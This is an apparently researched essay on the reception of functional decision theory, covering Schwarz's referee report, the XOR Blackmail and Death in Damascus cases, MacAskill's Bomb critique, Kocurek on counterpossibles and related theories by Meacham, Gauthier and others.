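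2. They say too little about how to reason from a mathematical falsehood. In mathematics anything follows from one, so "if FDT recommended two boxes" would imply both that the box is empty and that it holds a million. They also don't explain whether supposing a different output in one problem leaves FDT's outputs in other problems unchanged. If it doesn't, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else.
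3. Philosophers support the standard theories with general arguments as well as examples, including theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that one such theorem, by the philosopher James Joyce, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts it, because Joyce assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when it supposes that it acts differently, and supposing a mathematical falsehood arguably makes them incoherent.
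4. They keep saying that FDT "outperforms" its rivals, but have no neutral measure of performance. They limit the claim to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. A defender of CDT will reply that Newcomb's problem is then unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.
5. They do not mention two similar proposals, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and the one in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*.
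6. Their criticisms of CDT and EDT are mostly unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. Defenders of each theory reject many of the verdicts that Yudkowsky and Soares treat as obvious errors. The authors also ignore nearly all the detailed versions of CDT, and claim that under EDT an agent who is certain to do something must do it.

The preprint, which may differ from the text Schwarz refereed, confirms several of these points. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT. They cite a 1994 article by Gauthier as a source of similar ideas, but don't say how his proposal differs from theirs.

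Schwarz also asked why the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible. She could suppose instead that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. In the preprint, Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by considering an agent who asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reply that the predictor has modelled her actual function, so she would still have to imagine that function giving an output it does not give. Their reply works only if the predictor's model stays fixed on her actual function. But if she had been a different kind of person, the predictor would presumably have modelled that person.

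The authors could have addressed most of the complaints by rewriting. The main exception was the complaint about mathematical falsehoods, since nobody had an account of them. Schwarz still thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions, so he seems not to have required a complete account. He stressed that highly ranked journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and wrote that the editors rejected this one mainly because its presentation was not clear and accurate enough, not because its authors were outsiders.

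### Why Schwarz doubts the theory

Schwarz's objections to FDT itself start with blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer will reveal something ruinous you have done unless you make a single payment of $1. She predicts people's reactions extremely well, though not perfectly, and you are certain never to face a similar choice again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. He replies that you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid it. But he admits neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

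FDT leads to this advice only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. Suppose that ruin would cost you $1,000,000, that she threatens only people she expects to pay, and that she misjudges people with probability *e*:

- Average cost of being someone who refuses: *e* × $1,000,000
- Average cost of being someone who pays: (1 − *e*) × $1

Refusing to pay is cheaper only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million cases. If she were right 99% of the time, an FDT agent would pay the dollar too. The disagreement is easier to see with a larger demand, because refusing then makes sense in advance even if the blackmailer makes more mistakes.

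Whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents also depends on which cases we compare. Among people who have already received the threat, those who follow CDT do far better. If we also count how often people receive threats, selfish agents who follow FDT may do better. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should consider this wider measure, but even then the answer depends on the agent's environment, since somebody might set out to punish agents for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair, so it does not refute their actual claim.

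Schwarz's Procreation case avoids this reply, because nobody in it punishes anyone. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make his life miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Schwarz gives no numbers, but suppose that the man values a life with children at 80, a life without them at 100, and never existing at 0. Let *q* be the probability that he would exist if FDT recommended having no children:

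| | Have children | Have none |
|---|---|---|
| Value under CDT | 80 | 100 |
| Value under FDT | About 80 | 100 × *q* |

Under CDT he has no children, because he already exists and nothing he does can change that. Under FDT he has children if *q* is below about 80%, and so makes himself miserable to secure an existence he already has. His father's choice depends on the same function as his own, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem, so a defender cannot easily dismiss this case while keeping FDT's answer to that problem.

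Schwarz grants that real situations often resemble blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma, and that agents who refuse blackmail or cooperate with their twin can do well in them. But he thinks a designer could get the same behaviour by changing what a CDT agent wants. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own will stay silent, and a proud victim may prefer to expose the blackmailer whatever the consequences. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise.

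Readers defended FDT in the comments under Schwarz's post. One argued that the cases where FDT does worse are logically impossible, since a perfect blackmailer would never threaten someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz answered that the predictors in his cases can all make mistakes. Another reader quoted a popular LessWrong comment by the user dxu, who argued that someone facing blackmail may be only a hypothetical version of the real person, whose reaction the blackmailer is working out. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. For dxu's argument to work, he would have to doubt this or think that his choice should also take account of situations he knows he is not in.

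### XOR Blackmail

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) relied on cases they hoped would divide readers less than Newcomb's problem does. They presented the paper at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017, five months before the first version of Yudkowsky and Soares's preprint. Their example against EDT, XOR Blackmail, comes from Soares's earlier work with Fallenstein.

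A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter if exactly one of two things holds: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this. Logicians call the "exactly one of the two" condition "XOR".

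Under EDT she treats her choice as evidence about the termites:

- Pay: no termites, so she loses $1,000
- Refuse: termites, so she loses $1,000,000

She pays, although the payment does nothing to her house. Under FDT her decision can affect whether the letter comes, but not whether she has termites. Call the probability of termites *p*. An anonymised manuscript of the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives these values:

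- Pay: −$1,001,000 × *p* − $1,000 × (1 − *p*)
- Refuse: −$1,000,000 × *p*

Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. CDT gives the same advice, so this case counts only against EDT.

Soares had earlier calculated this slightly differently, in an exchange with an anonymous correspondent that MIRI published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. If the homeowner is someone who would pay, no letter comes when she has termites, so she loses the extra $1,000 only when she has no termites. Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − *p*). The advice is the same, but Soares says openly that the homeowner is not updating on the letter in her hand. The manuscript's equations also include states in which no letter arrives, but it does not discuss why she should still consider them.

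Soares's correspondent had objected that, with a perfect predictor, someone holding the letter can ensure by paying that she has no termites, since any other result would contradict the description of the case. Soares replied that paying has no effect on termites. Her policy determines only whether letters arrive when she has termites or when she doesn't, and being someone who pays costs her $1,000 whenever she has no termites.

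### Death in Damascus, with a coin and a mountain

The cases against CDT are variants of an old problem, Death in Damascus. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already perfectly predicted where she will be, and he has to go there. She values survival at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1. If she is confident that she will stay, CDT favours fleeing, since Death is then probably in Damascus and her choice cannot change where he is. As she becomes confident that she will flee, CDT starts to favour staying.

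Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had proposed that she should revise her beliefs until neither option looks better. If she thinks she will stay with probability *s*, staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − *s*) and fleeing is worth 1,000 × *s* − 1. These are equal at *s* = 0.5005. On Joyce's view she may do either, so she may spend a dollar to die in Aleppo. Under FDT, Death's location depends on the same function as hers, so she expects to die in either city and stays to save the dollar.

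Random Coin, which Soares and Levinstein take from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, raises the stakes. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the traveller can buy a truly random coin to choose the city for her. Death can predict whether she will buy it but not how it will land. Let *d* be her probability that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT her options are worth:

- Stay: 1,000 × (1 − *d*)
- Flee: 1,000 × *d*
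- Buy the coin: 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499

Whatever *d* is, either staying or fleeing is worth at least 500, so she never buys the coin and is certain to die. Under FDT, staying and fleeing are both worth nothing because Death will be wherever she goes, so she buys the coin and survives half the time.

Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, but they designed Death on Olympus to count against every standard version. The traveller can go to either city for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death misses her, she lives forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she talks to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

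| Traveller goes to | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent does better in either city than on Olympus. An agent that follows CDT treats Death's location as fixed, so she goes to a city, dies and gets 0. An agent that follows FDT considers only the cases where Death has gone to the same place as her, which are worth 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus, so she climbs Olympus and gets 500. An EDT agent does the same, though Soares and Levinstein think she does it for the wrong reason.

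A committed defender of CDT can still resist, because two-boxers already accept a loss of this kind in Newcomb's problem and Death on Olympus only makes it more vivid. The case will persuade readers who find it obvious that the traveller should climb, but Schwarz had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on this sort of supposedly obvious verdict. One of his examples was Ahmed's paper on Death, the source of Random Coin.

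Soares and Levinstein also discuss a case that seems to count against FDT. In Murder Lesion, 20% of people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot a tyrant but also makes them miss. Shooting is worth −30 for someone with the lesion and 10 for someone without it, and not shooting is worth 0. On the reading they work through, some people shoot or hold back automatically, and FDT decides only for the rest. For the rest, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average, so FDT recommends it. Soares and Levinstein concede that people who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers respond similarly when told that one-boxers are richer. MIRI was less cautious when it announced the paper, saying that FDT outperformed all earlier theories in every case, even though CDT does equally well in XOR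 Blackmail.

### From the workshop to the journal

MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* announced that The Journal of Philosophy had accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus". The paper appeared in May 2020, almost eleven years after Yudkowsky and Dai posted their theories on LessWrong. Levinstein was now listed as first author. According to his University of Illinois profile, he is a proponent of FDT "(on some days)".

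The workshop version and the anonymised manuscript make the same main argument, but differ in several places:

| | Workshop version, 2017 | Anonymised manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| How Death predicts the traveller | He runs a copy or near copy of her decision procedure | He may use any reliable method that depends on her procedure |
| XOR Blackmail under FDT | Argument in words | Argument in words and equations |
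| Newcomb's problem | Not "convincing in either direction" | Not "dispositive" |
| Earlier theories from MIRI and LessWrong | Names Yudkowsky's and Dai's | Hides the citations for anonymous review |

The change to how Death locates the traveller did the most to make the theory more precise. Soares and Levinstein wrote in the workshop version that good predictors use decision procedures that are the same as, or similar to, those of the people they predict. Someone could object that real predictors need not work that way. In the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death may look up the traveller's location in an appointment book. If the book is reliable, its entry depends on what her decision procedure returns.

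The manuscript also has a new example of a prediction that does not depend on the agent's procedure. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and a predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who follows FDT should then take both boxes, because the prediction would be the same whatever her function returned. The manuscript acknowledges that FDT still needs a general theory of when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm.

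In both texts, the authors concede that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, though they add that if FDT becomes the consensus theory, taking one box should become the consensus answer. This reverses the order of argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which opens its comparison of the theories with Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion.

The abstract also changed. In the published article, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), it says that EDT and CDT face "counterexamples", where both earlier texts had "fatal counterexamples". It also omits a closing sentence saying that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. Levinstein and Soares had not solved that problem, and Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that they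 admit in the 2020 article that no full account exists. Nothing public shows whether a referee, an editor or the authors wanted either change.

The manuscript would have avoided some of Schwarz's complaints about the other paper. It says plainly that an agent should "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", discusses Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT in detail, and does not claim that Joyce's theorem covers FDT. But it does not mention Fisher either, still claims that FDT agents "outperform" others, and has no better account of mathematical falsehoods. Most of these features were already in the workshop version, so they were not a response to Schwarz. The manuscript's clearer presentation and narrower claims probably helped, but it also had a different co-author and may have had more sympathetic referees.

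The biggest omission is updatelessness. Neither the workshop version nor the manuscript includes counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker or the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where FDT's advice is hardest to accept. A footnote in both says that the authors' favoured version of FDT has "a few more important differences", which "need not concern us here". The workshop version cites Dai's 2009 post for details, and in the manuscript that citation is hidden. MIRI had explained in 2017 that it meant FDT to involve fewer philosophical commitments than updateless decision theory and to be easier to explain. Its researchers still held the further commitments but did not ask the journal's readers to accept them.

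## How philosophers answered functional decision theory, 2018–2026

When Kocurek listed the problems facing functional decision theory (FDT) in 2024, he cited two critics, both of whom had published their criticisms online rather than in journals. Schwarz had written the post based on his referee report. The philosopher William MacAskill had posted his criticism on LessWrong in the same year that The Journal of Philosophy accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus".

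In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) wrote that many people on the forum took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little in public about why. He warned readers that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he probably wouldn't have time to answer comments. He had already revised a draft in response to feedback from Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI.

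### The Bomb case

In MacAskill's main example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if he takes that box he will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict his choice, and she put a bomb in Left if, and only if, she predicted that he would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict his choices again.

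Under FDT he should take Left. To see why, let *L* be the amount he would pay to avoid burning to death. Before the prediction, the average cost of each way of responding to such a note is:

- Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × *L*
- Take Right: about $100

Taking Left has the lower expected cost unless *L*, the price the agent puts on his life, is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's yearly output. FDT therefore recommends Left only to an agent who puts a finite price on his life, which most versions of expected utility theory require him to do.

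MacAskill thinks the advice violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for a principle he thinks any decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will give him should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent in Bomb can see that taking Left will kill him and taking Right will cost him $100. Under both CDT and EDT, he should take Right.

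Demski replied that almost nobody who would take Left ever finds a bomb there, so the agent who does is like a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that it was a bad bet. As he understands it, FDT judges a choice by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. He added that anyone who describes a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do across that whole process.

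A LessWrong user called Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and had edited "Cheating Death in Damascus", attacked Guaranteed Payoffs with a small-stakes version of counterfactual mugging. If you lose a fair coin toss, you are asked to pay $1. If you win, you get $2, but only if a good predictor expects that you would have paid had you lost. Being someone who pays is worth $0.50 on average, but under Guaranteed Payoffs you should refuse once you have lost. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made the same point about Parfit's hitchhiker, who, once he is in town, also knows exactly what he will lose by paying.

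These replies show that Guaranteed Payoffs is not neutral, since anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already rejected it. Demski's standard isn't neutral either, because a defender of CDT denies that an agent should be guided by probabilities he no longer holds. Bomb illustrates this disagreement clearly but doesn't settle it.

Another reader objected that Bomb relies on people's poor judgement about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, taking Left costs $10 on average and taking Right costs $99. FDT still recommends Left to someone who can see that Left will cost him $1,000 and Right $100. The choice has the same form as in Bomb, but a $1,000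 fine is easier to accept than burning to death.

Dai gave the most detailed reply, and he partly agreed with MacAskill. He pointed out that the case does not specify what the simulated agent sees:

- If the simulation sees no bomb, it takes Left. An agent who does see a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and updateless decision theory (UDT) tells him to take Right.
- If the simulation sees a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether he is the simulation or the real person. A purely selfish agent would reason that his choice makes no difference to him if he is the simulation and kills him if he is real, so he should take Right. UDT tells him to take Left.

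UDT gives that answer because it requires preferences about how the whole world goes, and these cannot include a special concern for whichever copy is "me". Dai thought this was a problem if the theory is meant for humans, who seem to have such a concern. It may not matter for an AI, since its designers need not make it selfish. One reader answered that even a selfish person would commit to Left before opening his eyes. Dai replied that the person in the case as described had made no such commitment.

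### Predictors who know only your nationality

Yudkowsky and Soares assumed that the predictor in Newcomb's problem models the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill objected that most ways of predicting people don't do this. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor only checks whether you are Scottish or English. Her prediction then doesn't seem to depend on your algorithm, so functional decision theory (FDT) tells you to take both boxes. Yet the usual reasons for taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked. If defenders of FDT say that the prediction does depend on your algorithm, they need an account of dependence to support this. Without one, MacAskill says, the theory is "a promissory note".

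Armstrong and Vaniver were willing to take both boxes in the nationality case. If the predictor looks only at something you cannot control, leaving the $1,000 behind gains you nothing. Another reader noticed that EDT might also recommend taking both boxes. An English participant who knows the rule knows that the opaque box is empty whatever he does, so his choice gives him no new evidence about its contents. The case is a Newcomb problem only for participants who do not know which of their features the predictor uses.

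Demski was less comfortable, agreeing that FDT probably recommends two boxes more often than its supporters would like, and he tried to describe a partial dependence. Suppose you are Scottish and take two boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots heard as children. If you had decided differently, those people might have too. With the usual payoffs, taking one box is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000). But a predictor who goes by what most Scots do might make the same prediction even if a tenth of them changed their minds.

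Neal developed the objection in 2026 with a predictor that someone could build. It sorts participants into categories by their observable traits and predicts that each will choose what earlier participants in the same category usually chose. If FDT recommends two boxes here, its followers end up poorer than one-boxers, so the argument from wealth counts against FDT as much as against CDT. FDT might instead recommend one box, on the grounds that earlier participants also had decision functions and would have chosen differently if your decision function had produced a different choice. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". If the predictor simulates the participant in full, he thinks CDT already recommends one box, so FDT adds nothing. He leaves open whether there are cases in between, with simulations too detailed to count as sorting by category but not detailed enough to be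 conscious.

A related objection is that FDT draws a sharp line where there is none. MacAskill imagines a physical process, such as a brain lesion, that affects both what people choose and what is in the box. He then makes the process gradually more complicated until it counts as a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Vaniver replied that any theory that picks the best option has sudden switches, just as you will at some point switch hotels if the price of one keeps rising slightly. Vaniver is right about sudden switches, but a hotel's price is a reason to choose one hotel over another. MacAskill doubts that a process becoming slightly more like an agent is a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

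*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a forum post from June 2026, removes the gradual change. One predictor checks for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. Another simulates people and always makes the same prediction as the first. Yet FDT recommends taking two boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second. A defender could reply that the predictions would differ if the agent's algorithm returned something else, because the simulation would change and the gene would not. This reply relies on a counterpossible, and nobody has worked out that part of the theory.

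### Two calculators

FDT also depends on facts about which physical systems run the same algorithm. Yudkowsky had explained his theory with two calculators that must show the same answer, and MacAskill used two calculators to argue that no such facts exist. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and reverses its sign. But if a minus sign marks positive numbers there, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines settles which description is right. Whether a predictor has run your algorithm would then depend on how someone chooses to interpret her outputs.

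He also thinks accounts of computation tend to count too many systems as running the same program. If a process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing whenever the agent considered a different choice.

Armstrong answered that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of the first can be translated into a state of the second. He argued that FDT needs only this. If a simulation of you outputs "une boîte" where you say "one box", you can still match the two outputs, and the problem determines which translation matters. Demski agreed with MacAskill that a satisfactory account must not link the agent to the economy, and he had no such account. But he thought many people need facts about computation anyway, because anyone who believes that a mind's suffering depends on what it computes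 rather than what it is made of has to say when a physical system is carrying out a given computation.

Armstrong's reply deals with translation but doesn't specify which systems to translate. A natural answer is to include whichever systems reliably match the agent's choice. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* points out that this would turn FDT into a version of EDT. A gene correlated with taking two boxes would then count as depending on the agent's choice, and so would the lesion in the smoking case, where FDT was supposed to do better than EDT.

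### Whether FDT gets more utility

Schwarz had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never defined what it means for one decision theory to outperform another. MacAskill found several meanings in their paper. He thought they were most often asking which theory an agent should run over a lifetime, which he treated as a question about decision procedures. Causal and evidential decision theory are usually meant as standards for judging single acts. A standard can be a poor procedure to follow, as in chess, where checkmate is the standard for winning but no one plays well by thinking only about it. Like Schwarz, MacAskill added that the best procedure depends on what the world is like.

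MacAskill himself proposes applying CDT separately to everything, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is better to be the kind of person who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what kind of person you are. Demski replied that this separation does not remove the main argument for FDT, which is that agents who follow CDT or EDT would often choose to switch to FDT for later problems.

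Demski also admitted that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" by not defining its standard in even a simple setting. He would define it as the expected utility of a whole plan, calculated with the probabilities the agent had before making any observations. MacAskill objected that someone who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches, then learns by tasting that he prefers hummus, would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski replied that the best plan is "choose whichever I turn out to like", which leads to hummus.

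Sjölander has since proposed a measure that belongs to none of the theories. A policy-maker who could make everyone follow the same theory, perhaps through education, would compare the average utility that each theory produced. In Newcomb's problem, let Δ be how much more often the predictor would expect two boxes if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Then CDT does better when

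Δ < *x*/*z*.

With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 0.001, so everyone is better off following EDT if the predictor responds even slightly to people's decision theory. If the predictor goes only by age, sex or education, they are better off following CDT. Sjölander does not discuss how FDT would score, but he assumes that theories which recommend the same act to everyone also produce the same predictions, so any theory that always recommends taking one box does as well as EDT. On this measure, Yudkowsky and Soares were right about predictors who respond to how people decide, and MacAskill was right that which theory does best depends on the world.

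### Kocurek on counterpossibles

The critics agreed that FDT lacks an account of counterpossibles. MacAskill added that the most natural account would be useless, because a world where 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336 would be one whose laws of nature have collapsed, and no one in it would have boxes to choose from. Demski argued that CDT faces a similar problem because physics is mathematical, so "what if I had acted differently?" is also a question about mathematics. Demski withdrew the argument after a reader replied that physicists can change the state of a system in a model without contradicting any mathematics.

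Kocurek, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, examined the problem in a short paper for the Amsterdam Colloquium, a conference on logic and language. He favours CDT but granted, for the sake of argument, FDT's answers to Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. He argued that most agents can avoid counterpossibles and that the rest can probably handle them.

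The first argument is that the question "What if my decision algorithm had recommended one box?" is ambiguous. It may be about the particular function the agent runs, which could not have returned anything else. Or it may be about whatever algorithm the agent would have had, and the agent could have had a different one. In the same way, the number 7 could not have been even, but a house numbered 7 could have had an even number. The second reading involves no impossibility, and Kocurek thinks FDT still gives its usual answers under it. Schwarz had suggested something similar in his report.

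The two readings are equivalent only if the agent is certain that it would still run the same function whatever that function returned. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. People rarely satisfy it, because they cannot observe their own decision procedures. An AI that can read its source code might satisfy it, as might a decision theorist who is sure of always following FDT. The solution therefore works best for people, although Yudkowsky developed the approach for AI.

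For agents that do satisfy the condition, Kocurek had to answer Schwarz's worry that supposing an impossibility makes an agent's probabilities incoherent. If you suppose that *A* is both true and false, then *A* and not-*A* each have probability 1, but the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek separates the agent's language from the theorist's. When the agent supposes something impossible, it imagines that some of its words have different meanings, which make the impossible sentence true. The theorist describing the agent keeps the ordinary meanings, so in the theorist's language the probabilities still add up to 1 and nothing is both true and false.

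This also gives a way to test a counterpossible. The agent looks for pairs of a possible world and a reinterpretation of its words that make the "if" part true, and checks whether the "then" part is also true. Kocurek doesn't say which reinterpretations count as reasonable, and he accepts that "in a sense" the problem remains.

In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on what else the AI reinterprets along with its own function. Suppose an AI that takes one box reinterprets the name of its function so that the function returns "two boxes". In the imagined case, the opaque box is empty if the AI reinterprets the predictor's model of the function in the same way, and full if it does not. Kocurek suggests that designers might have an AI learn by trial which dependencies lead to good results. He sets aside the cases where FDT's advice looks worst, including Bomb.

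Some AI researchers prefer to avoid counterpossibles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that are uncertain about their own future choices as well as their surroundings. They treat their own possible choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper presents this as a way to keep some of FDT's core intuitions while putting them on the firmer basis of ordinary probability theory. But EDT also treats an agent's choices as evidence, so although this approach preserves cooperation between similar agents, it may give up FDT's reason for rejecting EDT.

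### Older relatives

Several philosophers had proposed theories like FDT, most of them before it had a name. They differ mainly in what they ask the agent to evaluate:

| Philosopher | Main idea | Main difference from FDT |
|---|---|---|
| David Gauthier (1986) | It is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who are likely to cooperate, and rational to act on that disposition | Concerns people who can partly see one another's dispositions |
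| Justin Fisher | Act as the most beneficial disposition for such situations would have you act | Evaluates dispositions, not mathematical functions |
| Christopher Meacham (2010) | Do what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do at the start of your life | Needs no link between separate computations |
| Wolfgang Spohn (2012) | Take one box, on causal grounds, because the decision in effect comes before the prediction | Remains a version of CDT |
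| Preston Greene (2018) | Judge decision theories by how well their followers do | Gives a test for theories, not a rule for choosing |

Spohn thinks that when you think about the boxes, you only discover what you were already going to choose. Neal objects that people can think a question over and change their minds.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory is the closest to FDT. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) explains that it recommends taking one box because you would have wanted to bind yourself to that choice before the prediction. It gives the same advice as FDT in Bomb and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Meacham published it in a philosophy journal the year after Dai posted his updateless theory on LessWrong, and each had arrived at the idea of following an earlier plan. In a Cambridge University Press volume on Newcomb's problem,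 Greene mentioned FDT as an improvement on Meacham's theory.

Other theories had already recommended taking one box and following a plan you would have chosen earlier. FDT's new claim is that an agent should treat separate systems as linked because they compute the same function. Suppose two teams who have never met write programs that happen to use the same decision procedure, and the programs then play a prisoner's dilemma. Binding one program in advance would have no causal effect on the other, so a causal version of Meacham's theory gives neither program a reason to cooperate. Under FDT, both cooperate. This new claim is also the least finished part of FDT, because it depends on counterpossibles and on facts about when two systems run the same algorithm.

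### Who uses the theory, and for what

FDT's advice to take one box does not fully explain its lack of academic support, since many philosophers also favour taking one box, though more favour taking two. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 31% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 21% towards taking one, while almost half gave some other answer. In the 2020 survey, about 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

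Philosophers have mostly used FDT as an example in arguments about other theories. Isaacs and Levinstein use it to correct David Lewis's famous objection that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because its followers act to receive good news instead of to cause good outcomes. They think Lewis was right about EDT, but that Newcomb's problem does not show it, since FDT also recommends taking one box and does so for reasons other than receiving good news.

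To explain why, they divide the facts that matter into those an act can influence, *C*, and all the others, *K*. The value of an act *A* is then:

- EDT: Σ Pr(*K* | *A*) Σ Pr(*C* | *K*, *A*) *u*(*K*, *C*, *A*)
- CDT: Σ Pr(*K*) Σ Pr(*C* | *K*, *A*) *u*(*K*, *C*, *A*)

Under EDT, the act can change the agent's probabilities for facts that the act does not influence. FDT uses the same formula as CDT, but in Newcomb's problem the prediction belongs to *C* instead of *K*.

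Their own case against EDT is called Torture. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. He then goes through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. The light is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red, and then he forgets the round. He knows he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

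- If he does not pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails.
- If he pays, the two lights are either red and red, or green and red. In the first case the second light means nothing, so the probability of tails is 90%. In the second case the lights cancel out and it is 50%. His confidence is therefore somewhere between the two.

John pays under EDT because paying makes torture look less likely, but he keeps his dollar under CDT and FDT because nothing he does can affect the coin. The argument assumes that seeing a red light now gives John stronger evidence than learning only that he sees red at least once. Some philosophers deny this, and Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the case fails if those philosophers are right.

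They also cite XOR Blackmail, the termite case from Soares and Fallenstein, as evidence against EDT, but they prefer the Torture case because it involves no extraordinary predictor. Sjölander, who works at the Karolinska Institute and has no connection with MIRI, lists XOR Blackmail with Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus among the problems on which decision theories disagree. He also compares the variable for the agent's decision theory in his own model with the one Levinstein and Soares used for the agent's algorithm. But he criticises them for giving no formal reason for their claim that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right. XOR Blackmail, which began at MIRI, has thus entered the academic literature separately from the theory it was meant to support.

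In 2024, Levinstein and Isaacs neither accepted nor rejected FDT. They wrote that it has flaws, "whatever they may be", and defended it only against the charge of managing the news, "[w]hatever the merits or demerits" it has otherwise. Levinstein's university profile had said that he supported FDT on some days. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* first counted him as FDT's one academic supporter, then added a correction saying that he does not hold the view and that the number is "literally zero". The correction is the blogger's report, not a statement by Levinstein, and the count is a rough impression, but none of the academic work described here adopts FDT.

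LessWrong users did not welcome the criticism. The post had −13 points on LessWrong and 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum when a copy of MacAskill's page recorded the scores. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that its tone was insulting, and the low score on LessWrong may reflect the tone as much as the arguments.

### Commitment, and how MIRI presented the theory

In July 2026 another forum writer suggested that LessWrong's decision theorists should stop claiming to have a better account of rational choice. Nearly everyone agrees that it can help to commit yourself in advance, for instance to refusing blackmail. The writer proposed making one general commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who makes this commitment will act as FDT recommends, and can still agree with philosophers that some of the resulting acts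 are irrational when considered individually.

The proposal includes a clearer version of Bomb. The predictor has forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb in the Left box, which answers Dai's question about what the simulation sees. The Right box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A person who has made the general commitment takes Left and dies, out of something like loyalty to his earlier self. The advice to take Left is as hard to accept as before, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to call it rational.

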